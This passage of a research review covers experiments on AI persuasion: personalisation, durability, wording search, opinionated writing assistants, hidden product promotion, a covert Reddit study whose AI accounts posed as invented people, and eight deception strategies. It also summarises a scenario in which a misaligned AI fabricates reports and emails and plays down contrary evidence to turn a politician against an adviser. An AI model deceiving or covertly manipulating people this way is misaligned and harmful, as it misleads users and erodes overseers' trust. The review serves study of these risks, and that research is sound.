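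Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14. But when Liu and colleagues considered several features of the language together, length no longer explained a significant part of Claude's lead of nearly 8 points. Only Claude's use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely" did, and it accounted for about 1.4 points.

In the expert experiments, by contrast, the models used fewer words expressing certainty than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce the models' lead. DeepSeek also used them more often than Claude but was less persuasive. Certainty may help more in a quiz, where one answer is correct and a confident partner probably knows it, than in an argument about policy. Even if certainty did explain the models' advantage, it would also count as an ordinary gain, because sounding sure is a very old persuasion technique.

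### From opinions to actions

In the expert team's fourth experiment, eighteen canvassers from the same firm tried to persuade people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted the same task, with an instruction to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 per cent of the bonus and Claude by 21.3 per cent. Claude's lead of 14.7 points amounts to about 15 pence per person. Claude persuaded somewhat more people to give, and its donors also gave more. Clark reported a lead of 10.8 points, from an earlier version of the study.

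Facts may help less in getting people to act than in changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked models to get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Across two experiments with 14,779 British adults, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second. In the second experiment, telling the model to use facts about the issue was among the best instructions for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures. It raised the share who signed by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for an instruction that let the model combine every method.

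Opinions moved most in the conditions where people said they had learned most, but those conditions did not produce more signatures. This is probably because the conversations changed the opinions of people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. Asking supporters who have not got round to signing to plan when they will do it, or to agree to something small first, may help more than giving them another statistic. Both requests did well in the experiment.

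So the number of claims is a good explanation of how models change opinions in a short chat, but not of how they get people to act. The methods that got people to act were familiar, since the researchers took all eight from existing work on persuasion.

### How long the effects last

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the listeners from the expert experiments for their opinions again. Of those who had taken part in the policy conversations, 2,782 answered, between five and ten months after the conversations.

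| | Straight after the conversation (points) | Five to ten months later (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Effect of human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

The human effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI effect was small but still detectable, and the difference between the two had shrunk to 1.5 points. When listeners received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, those who had talked to Claude about Save the Children did not give detectably more of it than those who had talked to a canvasser or had a neutral chat.

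Most of the fading probably happens early. If the AI effect had shrunk by the same proportion each month to reach 15 per cent of its original size after ten months, about 83 per cent would have remained after the first month. In the 2025 experiments, only 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. The comparison is rough because the models and issues were different, but it suggests that much of the effect fades within weeks and a small part lasts much longer.

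That small part is evidence that listeners weren't only telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. It also makes a single conversation before an election less alarming, unless it takes place in the last few days.

Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up matters much more, but these experiments did not measure it. If each of ten conversations had a lasting effect of 1.9 points, a chatbot could permanently move someone by 19 points. If later conversations mostly repeated the first, the total might be little more than 1.9. People might even become harder to persuade as they get used to a chatbot. In the quiz run by Liu and colleagues, Claude's lead over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about one point with every question. Players who had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards, 60.5 per cent of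 the time instead of 72.6. There was no such change with human persuaders. But wrong answers are fairly easy to notice in a quiz, and someone who talks politics with a chatbot every evening may never get such a clear warning that its advice can be wrong.

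## How much personal information and choice of words add

In most experiments, giving a language model personal information about its listener has made it only slightly more persuasive. Better wording also helps, but the gains grow slowly as a model searches through more versions of a message. People who think ordinary improvements would be enough for superhuman persuasion often name personal information and wording first. If both add little, their case depends more on how much information a model can supply, how much time it can spend with people and how many people it can reach.

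### The largest test of personalisation

In their 2025 experiments on political conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of fitting a model's arguments to the listener. In the simplest, they added the listener's starting opinion and written reasons for it to the model's instructions. They also trained models on conversations labelled with that information and nine further details, such as age, gender and party. Finally, they had a reward model use all this information when choosing among draft replies.

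Personalisation added an average of 0.43 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to a persuasive effect of 8.5 points, and the sample was large enough that this gain is unlikely to be due to chance. No method of personalisation added more than one point in any of the experiments. Telling the models to use facts added about five times as much as personalisation did. A gain of half a point could still matter in a close election.

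Personalisation can help only if people differ in which messages move them. Suppose a model can defend a new railway on economic or environmental grounds. Half of its listeners move 10 points when they hear the economic argument and 6 when they hear the environmental one, and the other half do the reverse. A model that uses the same argument on everyone gets 8 points on average, while one that always knows which kind of listener it has gets 10. If it guesses correctly 60 per cent of the time, it gets

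0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4 points,

which is close to the gain in the real experiments. But a model that never guessed wrong would also get 8.4 if each listener's better argument moved them 8.4 points and the worse one 7.6. So a small gain could mean that people respond to much the same arguments, or that current models are bad at telling people apart. Hackenburg and colleagues favour the former explanation. If the latter is right, a better model could get much more out of the same data.

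### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) seemed at first to show a much larger effect. In the experiment, 900 people debated questions such as whether students should wear uniforms for ten minutes each. Each participant argued for a randomly chosen side against either another person or GPT-4. In half of the conditions, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

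The researchers compared the odds that participants ended up agreeing more with their opponent. The table gives the change in those odds relative to a human opponent who had no personal details about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with personal details | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
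| Human with personal details | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

An increase of 81.2 per cent means that when the two opponents were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 with personal details did better than the human about 64.4 per cent of the time (1.812 / 2.812).

Only the first row is statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the personal details made the difference, because the confidence intervals for GPT-4 with and without them overlap a good deal. Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 directly gives 1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49, or 49 per cent higher odds with the details. The original article called this difference significant (P = 0.04). In *Author Correction*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) reported that they had made a calculation error and that the correct P value is 0.07, with a confidence interval from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent.

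GPT-4 with personal details out-argued ordinary people, but the experiment does not establish that the details were the reason. The interval for the details' effect is wide enough to include a very small benefit like the one Hackenburg and colleagues measured, so the two studies do not conflict.

The debate format may have mattered too. Participants had to argue for their assigned side, and they tended to finish more convinced of it than when they started, except when their opponent was GPT-4 with personal details. The debates therefore partly tested whether an opponent could overcome the effect of people's own arguments, which is a different task from persuading someone who is mostly listening and asking questions. GPT-4 could also write only one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not present many facts, as later models did. On topics where people already had strong opinions, even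 its lead over human opponents was not statistically significant.

### Personalised compared with what?

Earlier studies of targeted messages reached opposite conclusions, partly because they made different comparisons. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (2024), Matz, Teeny and colleagues had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone advertisements for different personalities, such as extraverts and introverts. They asked 120 participants which advertisement in each pair was more effective. People who scored higher on extraversion, openness or conscientiousness tended to prefer the advertisement written for that trait, but there was no such pattern for agreeableness. The researchers found the same in a second sample of 471, even when they told people that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities.

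Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, also reported that political advertisements did better when they matched the reader's personality. But they too asked people how persuasive they found the advertisements, and someone can rate an advertisement highly without changing their mind.

The iPhone studies also compared an advertisement aimed at the reader's personality with one aimed at the opposite personality. An introvert might prefer the quiet version only because the noisy one is annoying, so this comparison doesn't show what an advertiser needs to know, which is whether a personalised advertisement beats the best one written for everybody.

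Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, made both comparisons. GPT-4 wrote messages of about 200 words on four political issues. Some people read a message written for their own profile of up to nine facts, some read one written for a false profile, and others read the best message GPT-4 could write without a profile. The table shows how many points each kind of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

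| Issue | False profile | Correct profile | No profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

On average, messages with the correct profile did 1.7 points better than those with a false profile, but 1.4 points worse than those with no profile. Neither average difference was statistically significant, but both differences were significant on the issue of NATO. Comparing only correct and false profiles on that issue would have suggested that personalisation worked, even though messages with no profile did better.

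More facts about the reader did not clearly help either, as each extra one added 0.13 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. They suggest that GPT-4 may have misjudged what particular groups believe, or reduced them to stereotypes. People were also 3 percentage points more likely to think an AI had written the message when it matched their profile. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with their critics that better models or methods might reveal an advantage that the study with GPT-4 did not.

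A more recent experiment with real money found some benefit from personalisation. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short social media posts for six cancer charities and let them donate a ten-cent bonus. The profiles used for personalisation covered age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first of two studies, with 658 people, posts written for the wrong kind of reader did worse, but correct personalisation brought no clear gain over a generic post. The second study, with 642 people, did find a clear gain. Donating a ten-cent bonus is a very weak test of whether people will act, but it is a better test than asking them how persuasive they found a post.

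*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) suggests that results differ because researchers use personal data in different ways. A model can use someone's job or family to make the same argument feel relevant, for example by telling a nurse about another nurse's pension, or it can choose a different argument to suit the person's values. Choosing a different argument might work better, but richer data alone doesn't guarantee a large effect. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their opinions and still gained less than a point.

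That gain may be small partly because a model that starts with no information about a listener soon learns something from their replies. If someone says they object to a railway because of the noise, the model has the fact it most needs, and knowing their age and employment may add little. Experiments on conversation therefore measure the value of giving the model extra information in advance, not the full value of fitting an argument to a person. Learning from replies cannot explain why profiles failed to improve single messages, because nobody replied to those. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

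### Memories and signals from the body

Most of these experiments gave the model a short list of facts, whereas a chatbot that people use every day can build up a much longer record. *MERIT* (2026) describes a persuader designed to build such a record over years of conversations with the same person. It would store what they had discussed, how trusting and receptive the person seemed, which strategies had worked and what concessions each side had made. In principle, the record of strategies is the most useful part, because the persuader could use what had worked on someone before instead of having to infer from their age or personality which arguments they find convincing.

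Evidence from people is much more modest so far. In Akbulut and colleagues' five-day experiment on relationship advice, giving the chatbot either a memory of earlier conversations or people's survey answers, with instructions to personalise, at first made people less willing to follow its advice. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to remember on the first day, so the instructions to personalise may have put people off. Willingness then rose in every group, and it rose fastest among people whose chatbot had their survey answers.

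After the last session, participants had to find new uses for a household object and could accept suggestions from an AI. Those who had used the chatbot with a memory accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions than the control group, but no more of the impossible ones. This was one of many comparisons that the researchers had not planned in advance, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The task also tested trust in suggestions, not political opinions.

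Memory might matter more by encouraging people to reveal more about themselves. The number of personal details people shared rose from day to day in every group, but it rose about 60 per cent faster with the chatbot that remembered them. This result was also unplanned. If it holds up, people would tell a chatbot with a memory more, and the chatbot would also retain more of what they said.

A persuader could also use signals that people do not put into words. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) tested a chatbot that could adapt to physiological signals from its user. People moved towards its position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing, compared with 12 of 46 without. That difference is far larger than any from age or party, plausibly because a persuader could use readings taken during the conversation to judge how the user is responding to its current argument. But the study had only 93 conversations,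 and its estimate that sensing tripled the odds of movement has a confidence interval from 1.5 to 6.8 times. Large effects found in small experiments often shrink in replications. A chatbot that sees only text would also not have these signals.

### The covert experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether a model could infer personal details about people who did not know they were in an experiment, and use those details to persuade them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, their AI accounts replied to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions. Users there award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider.

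According to their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, the researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the "community aligned" condition, the researchers used a model they had trained on past replies that had earned deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one by comparing them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winning reply before an account posted it, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes.

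| Condition | Replies that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% |
| Generic | 16.8% |
| Community aligned | 9.0% |
| Ordinary human replies | 2.7% |

Personalisation added only 1.2 percentage points. The researchers analysed 478 of the original 1,061 posts, leaving out the rest because users had since deleted them. If the 478 were spread evenly across the conditions, the margin of error on the difference between two conditions would be about 8 points. The experiment was therefore too small to detect a benefit of the size found in the political conversations, and it showed no sign of a large one. Training on successful replies seems to have made the model worse, and the same method also failed in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

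The lead over human users is much larger but harder to interpret. The personalised replies did better than about 99 per cent of regular commenters, but those commenters were not part of the random assignment. They may have written a quick sentence on their phones, while the AI accounts posted the best of 16 drafts. The accounts also invented life stories. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that they posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. An honest commenter won't have an ideal personal experience for every argument, so some of the lead may come from willingness to lie rather than skill with words.

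Neither the forum's users nor its moderators had agreed to this, and the forum's rules ban undisclosed AI. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* quotes the moderators, who called it "psychological manipulation", and the researchers, who replied that "the benefits outweigh the risks". The moderators' objection is strong because users had come to discuss their opinions with other people, sometimes on painful subjects, and the researchers profiled them and told them false stories without giving them a chance to refuse. The deception was useful because people behave differently when they know an experimenter is watching, but that doesn't make up for the missing consent.

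Reddit banned the accounts and said it was making formal legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had called the project "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its advice was not binding. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* adds that the committee later gave the project's leader a formal warning, though it judged the risks minimal. The committee did not ask the researchers to withhold their findings, but they decided not to publish the full study. The extended abstract still circulates.

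### The same content in different words

The effect of wording is hard to measure because rewriting a message usually changes its meaning slightly. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Singh, Singla and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1978 experiment that came close to isolating it. When someone asked to use a photocopier for five pages, 60 per cent of people agreed. When the person added "because I need to make copies", which is hardly a reason, 93 per cent did. This is a large effect, but letting someone copy five pages is a very small favour.

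Singh and colleagues looked for similar effects in company posts on Twitter. They call it "transsuasion" when a message is rewritten to be more persuasive while the sender, audience, time and channel stay the same. They collected about 1.57 million pairs of posts. In most pairs, both posts came from the same account within 45 days of each other and had similar meanings, but one got many more likes. For example, one Greenpeace post said that some photos might convince readers about climate change, and another said "WATCH. But do not WAIT."

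PersuasionBench, the set of tests the researchers built from this collection, includes a task in which a model picks the more popular of two posts. Random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was right 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4 56 per cent, while GPT-3.5 did slightly worse than chance. A much smaller model that the researchers trained on their data reached 79 per cent.

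The pairs do not show how much wording matters, because the researchers chose them for their difference in likes. If a company posted the same sentence twice, one copy might get many more likes by luck, and luck probably explains the difference in some of the pairs. But the trained model could not have reached 79 per cent if all the differences were luck. Something in the posts predicts their popularity, and most models had not learned what it was. Popularity is also different from persuasion, since people mostly like posts they already agree with.

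People may be no better at this kind of prediction. Singh and colleagues worked with marketers at a large company who had spent more than $10 million on over 1,000 advertisements in a year. The amount the marketers spent on an advertisement did not correlate significantly with how well it did. This is only indirect evidence about their judgement, because a company may spend heavily on advertising an important product even if nobody thinks the advertisement is good.

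Models did better at writing posts than at judging them, at least according to a program the researchers had trained to predict likes. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 improved unpopular and middling posts but made popular ones worse. Repeated rewriting stopped helping after about three rounds. The study contradicts itself on how often GPT-4o lost to the best human writing, giving 36 per cent in the summary and 64 per cent in the main text. Either figure would be weak evidence, because it rests on the program's predictions.

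In the charity experiments, Caffier and colleagues gave GPT-4.5 and human writers the same instructions and a limit of 280 characters. The model's posts raised slightly more money than those of writers with academic training in behavioural science in one study, and slightly more than those of paid members of the public in the other. The writers could choose different appeals as well as different words, so the experiments did not test wording alone. Still, 280 characters leave little room for extra facts, so the model's lead probably came from its phrasing.

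### Searching for the best version

A model can write a thousand versions of a message in the time it takes a person to write one, but it can send each listener only one. The benefit of writing more versions depends on how well the model can identify the most persuasive one.

Suppose the versions differ in persuasive effect with a standard deviation of 1 point, following the usual bell curve. If a model writes n versions and sends the one that its predictor rates highest, the average gain over a version picked at random is

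gain = r × σ × m(n),

where σ is the standard deviation, r is the correlation between the predicted and true effects, and m(n) is how far above average the best of n draws from a standard bell curve typically falls.

| Versions | Gain with perfect prediction (points) | Gain with a correlation of 0.3 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.46 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 1.46 |

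With the weaker predictor, a million versions produce the same gain as ten versions with a perfect predictor. Going from 100 versions to 1,000 adds only about 0.2 points, while doubling the correlation from 0.3 to 0.6 would double the gain with no extra versions.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of what search could add in a real conversation. For the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, choosing from at least 12 drafts at each turn added 2.3 points. The best of 12 drafts is typically 1.63 standard deviations above average, so if the gains from seven replies added up, r × σ would be about 2.3 / (7 × 1.63) ≈ 0.2 points per reply. On that assumption, choosing from a thousand drafts per reply instead of 12 would about double the total gain, to 4.6 points. For leading commercial models, it would raise the total gain from 0.6 points to about 1.3.

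These estimates may be too low. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their reward model could choose only among drafts written under the same instruction. If it could also choose between, say, a story and a list of statistics, the drafts would differ more and the best would be further above the average.

The estimates may also be too high, because the more versions a model writes, the more likely it is that the predictor's highest score is far too high.

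The calculation also assumes that the persuasiveness of messages follows a bell curve, which makes exceptionally persuasive ones very rare. If a few wordings worked far better than the rest, a long search would improve persuasion much more than the table shows, but only if the predictor could identify them.

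## Influence that people do not notice

People check only a small part of what others tell them, and a persuader could exploit this with messages that are easy to understand and need not be perfectly worded. A model could therefore gain influence without getting better at arguing, as long as people came to trust it or paid attention to something else.

### An adviser that is usually right

The online essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that a very capable AI would give good advice nearly all the time, so it would be in its users' interest to trust it, and they would have little reason to check the rare piece of false advice. The essay therefore considers it a mistake to picture AI persuasion as a sales pitch. It assumes an AI that is better than people at every kind of remote work and wants them to believe particular falsehoods,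 perhaps because it seeks power or because a foreign state has tampered with its training.

In the essay's main example, an AI wants a busy politician to distrust a longtime adviser, so it tells the politician that the adviser is secretly undermining them. Over the next month, the chief of staff mentions that the adviser is hardly ever at work, a think tank report criticises the adviser's record on foreign policy, and angry constituent emails arrive about an issue the adviser had said to ignore. The AI has fabricated that report and some of the emails. When the politician asks for evidence in the adviser's favour, the AI supplies the weakest it can find. The politician also remembers dismissing the AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, after which the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs.

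It is usually sensible to defer to such an adviser. Suppose that the AI is right about 95 per cent of yes-or-no questions, the politician is right about 70 per cent, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.95 × 0.30) / (0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.70) ≈ 89 per cent.

A politician who always defers to the AI will therefore do better than one who never does, at least while the AI is honest. But a few lies would barely change its accuracy record. If the AI gives 1,000 pieces of advice a year and makes 50 honest mistakes, five deliberate lies would lower its accuracy only from 95 to 94.5 per cent, and it could save those lies for the most important decisions.

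The essay suggests that the AI would seldom need to lie outright, because it could highlight the evidence for one side and ignore the rest. It could also make one source look like several. Suppose the politician starts with odds of 20 to 1 against the adviser being disloyal, and each new piece of evidence is three times as likely to turn up if the adviser is disloyal. Six independent pieces raise the probability of disloyalty to

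3⁶ / (3⁶ + 20) ≈ 97 per cent.

If all six pieces of evidence come from the same AI, together they should count as no more than one, and the probability should be at most 3 / (3 + 20) ≈ 13 per cent. The politician wrongly treats the report, the emails and the AI's own warning as independent evidence.

People already pass on AI text without changing it much. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports experiments on political writing, involving 2,939 writers, in which people edited the AI's paragraph only 23 per cent of the time. A commenter on the essay describes a British case in which police banned Israeli football fans from a match and cited evidence that an AI had made up, including an earlier visit by the team that never happened. The local police chief resigned. The error seems to have been accidental, but a deliberate falsehood could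 spread in the same way. The case also shows that outsiders can catch such errors when a decision is public and controversial.

The essay gives reasons to doubt that the truth would usually come out. An AI that summarises the politician's reading could leave out the adviser's defence, and one angry conversation might not outweigh a month of apparent evidence. The essay compares this with tobacco executives, who maintained for years that smoking was safe, but they may not have believed it, so the comparison is weak evidence about sincere belief. A second AI could expose the first, but only if it was disposed to and was in a position to notice the lie. Even then, the politician might dismiss the disagreement as an ordinary AI mistake.

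The plan works only if the chief of staff, the think tank and the inbox all depend on the same AI, or on AIs that cooperate. An aide could spoil it by phoning the adviser's office. The essay also makes a fairly modest claim, that AI will convince most people of things slightly outside what they would normally accept, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

### Whether this is really persuasion

One commenter objected that the essay describes deference to competence, which hardly depends on skill at persuasion. Politicians already rely on technical advisers, who often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and democracies have survived this. The commenter expected AI advisers to cause similar problems unless events became so confusing that politicians had to defer on almost everything.

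The essay's author agreed that the AI might not need to be very persuasive, because much of its influence would come from trust and control over information. But the author expected AI to have more reach than human advisers, who leave politicians to do most of the thinking and rarely influence many decision makers at once.

The commenter is right that using deference takes little persuasive skill. But an AI that uses deference to plant a falsehood is still manipulating the politician, under the definition that Jones and Bergen use, and the loyal adviser still loses the politician's trust. The outcome is as bad as it would be if the AI had relied on persuasive skill.

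It does matter for predicting when such harm could happen. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure how far a model changes a stranger's views in one short conversation. A model that does badly in them could still be dangerous to someone who has relied on it for a year, and much more so than a brilliant debater that nobody relies on. If the essay is right, the risk will grow as models become more useful and more widely used, even if their persuasion scores stay the same.

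The comparison with human advisers is reassuring only while politicians hear from advisers with different biases, which partly cancel out. If every office uses the same model, they all get advice biased in the same direction, so the biases don't cancel out.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

Experiments on writing assistants come closer to testing unnoticed influence than debates with a chatbot do, because the assistant seems to be there only to help people write. In an early experiment, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while the others had an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set by the researchers to favour one side.

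People whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely to argue that it was good for society. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said it was good, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Laziness does not fully explain the change in what people wrote, since even those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences leaned towards the assistant's side.

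Few people noticed the assistant's influence. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with it, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed, said its suggestions were unbalanced. About 20 per cent of those who disagreed thought it had influenced their argument. However, the researchers did not ask for people's opinions beforehand, so they could compare groups but not track how individuals changed.

Some of the same researchers fixed this in a larger study led by Sterling Williams-Ceci. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in schools. Those with a slanted assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. This equals about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100, roughly what leading models achieved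 by arguing openly with strangers, although the topics and questions differed. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggestions. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing moved less, so the information alone can't explain the whole effect.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before having them write about the death penalty, felons' right to vote, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. Telling people about the bias, whether before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

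Disclosure worked better in the chatbot experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, perhaps because readers can discount what somebody else says, whereas someone who has just written a paragraph in favour of fracking would have to discount their own words. This explanation fits the interviews in *Reactive Writers* (2026), in which people who wrote with AI felt fully in control and did not notice its influence.

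Jakesch and colleagues found a shift about six times as large as the one Velez and colleagues found with their stealth chatbot. The most likely reason is that the chatbot seldom raised its topic, while the writing assistants made suggestions on the same topic that the researchers asked about minutes later. Nobody has shown that the writing assistants' effect lasts for weeks.

### Hidden promotion in a bookshop

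A persuader that wants to stay unnoticed may have to accept less influence. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 Americans choose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to promote. Afterwards they asked people whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favoured. Each person's detection score is the share of the books they named that had been promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

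| How the shop promoted books | Chose a promoted book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, promoted books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, promoted books first but with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

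Listing the promoted books first did little. When a chatbot tried to persuade people, the rate was nearly three times that on the search page, and the drop with labels was small enough to be chance. Hiding the chatbot's intent halved the detection score, but it also cut the chatbot's advantage over the search page from 38.8 points to 18.3. The comparison between the hidden and open versions is slightly less secure because the hidden one ran a few weeks later, in a separate experiment.

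People were most likely to pick a promoted book when the chatbot attached caveats to the alternatives or described them perfunctorily. Praise for the promoted book, which the chatbots gave almost every time, was a weaker predictor. Playing down the alternatives is a form of the selective emphasis the essay describes, and it is hard to spot because each dull description looks harmless on its own. The link is only a correlation, since the models chose their own tactics in each conversation.

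The stakes were low, and people would probably look harder at the alternatives when choosing a pension than when choosing a book. Participants could swap their book for $1, and those a chatbot had persuaded were no keener to swap than anyone else. When the researchers revealed the promotion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced active persuasion.

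### False claims that sound like true ones

Suspicion may give people little protection against a persuader who makes things up. In the 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers, Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up" and compared the answers with the share of the partner's claims that fact-checking found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means that accuracy accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in suspicion.

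Inaccurate claims were also linked as strongly as accurate ones to listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot, and about as strongly to how far their opinions moved. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but listeners could hardly tell the difference.

Most people can't tell offhand whether a figure about British policy is right, so this doesn't show that the models are unusually good at deceiving people. An expert on the issue, or anyone with time to look things up, would presumably do better. But people who follow an assistant's advice on questions they can't check should not expect to notice when it is false.

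### Eight ways to deceive a reader

If listeners rarely recognise false claims, a model might be more persuasive if it deceived them on purpose. Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?*, collected 3,360 deceptive arguments from four families of models and sorted the tricks into eight strategies. They had Claude Sonnet 4 write messages of 250 to 300 words that each used one strategy, and showed them to 602 people in random groups of about 60. Another group read purely factual arguments, and one more read messages that mixed three strategies. Each person rated ten topics, such as lab-grown meat and space tourism, from 1 to 7 before and after reading. Half of the messages opposed the reader's opinion and half supported it.

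Four strategies did significantly better when the message opposed the reader. The table shows how often opinion moved at all in the intended direction.

| Strategy | What the message does | Opposing the reader | Supporting the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information manipulation | Invents facts or picks data selectively | 69.7% | 35.2% |
| Uncertainty exploitation | Keeps its claim vague and leaves opponents to disprove it | 57.3% | 28.2% |
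| Authority misuse | Invents or misuses expert support | 39.7% | 27.0% |
| Topic manipulation | Changes the subject or attacks opponents | 39.0% | 27.3% |

Part of the difference between the last two columns may come from the scale, because someone who already answers 7 cannot move further up. The comparison with honest, factual messages is more informative. Of the six strategies, only information manipulation and uncertainty exploitation moved opposed readers significantly further than those messages did. The other four were emotional manipulation, logical fallacies, appeals to social norms and slanted framing. Mixing three strategies worked no better than the best single one.

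People who knew little about a topic were the most easily swayed by those two successful strategies. People who scored low on a short test of whether they question their intuitive answers were more susceptible to changes of subject and slanted framing. People's general trust in AI made no significant difference, so a general distrust of chatbots may protect people less than knowing something about the subject.

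Ten more people read the messages and thought aloud. One called a statistic "too absurdly high" but found the argument plausible without it. Another doubted the figures used to argue for banning petrol cars but still moved from strong opposition to neutral. So noticing a falsehood did not always stop people from being persuaded, because they had already accepted the argument it supported. Ten people are too few to show how common this is.

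These results seem to conflict with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which telling a large model to make things up did not make it more persuasive. The results may differ because a model in conversation can already supply many claims, while a single short message gains more from one striking invented number. Yeo and colleagues also chose topics on which many people had no firm opinion. They used only one message for each combination of topic, strategy and side, so a few unusually good or bad messages could have affected the ranking.

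### Unnoticed does not mean incomprehensible

On balance, this evidence supports the case for ordinary gains. Every method in these experiments is familiar, and people who were not the targets could explain much of what the models did. In the bookshop, for example, the open chatbot outsold the hidden one by 20.5 percentage points. The customers missed the influence, but it was visible in the transcripts. When Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the tactics and language they had measured there, such as caveats and the length of descriptions, the gap shrank to 1.7 points.

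The writing assistants are a less clear case, because nobody knows exactly why they change opinions. Williams-Ceci suggests that people may adjust their attitudes to match what they have written, infer their attitudes from it, or find the assistant's side easier to call to mind. Psychologists proposed all three explanations long before language models existed, and all three are plausible, so not knowing which of them apply does not make the effect incomprehensible.

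People who expect opaque strategies can fairly object that researchers who look for known tactics will mostly find known tactics. The targets of a strange method probably would not report it either. Selective emphasis is also harder to detect than a false claim, because an auditor has to know what the model left out. A better test would give experienced persuaders the full transcripts and the evidence the model could have used, then ask them which view the model was promoting and how. If they consistently could not tell, but readers' opinions kept shifting, the influence would be opaque to experts as well as unnoticed by readers.

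## Whether any strange route into human judgement has been found

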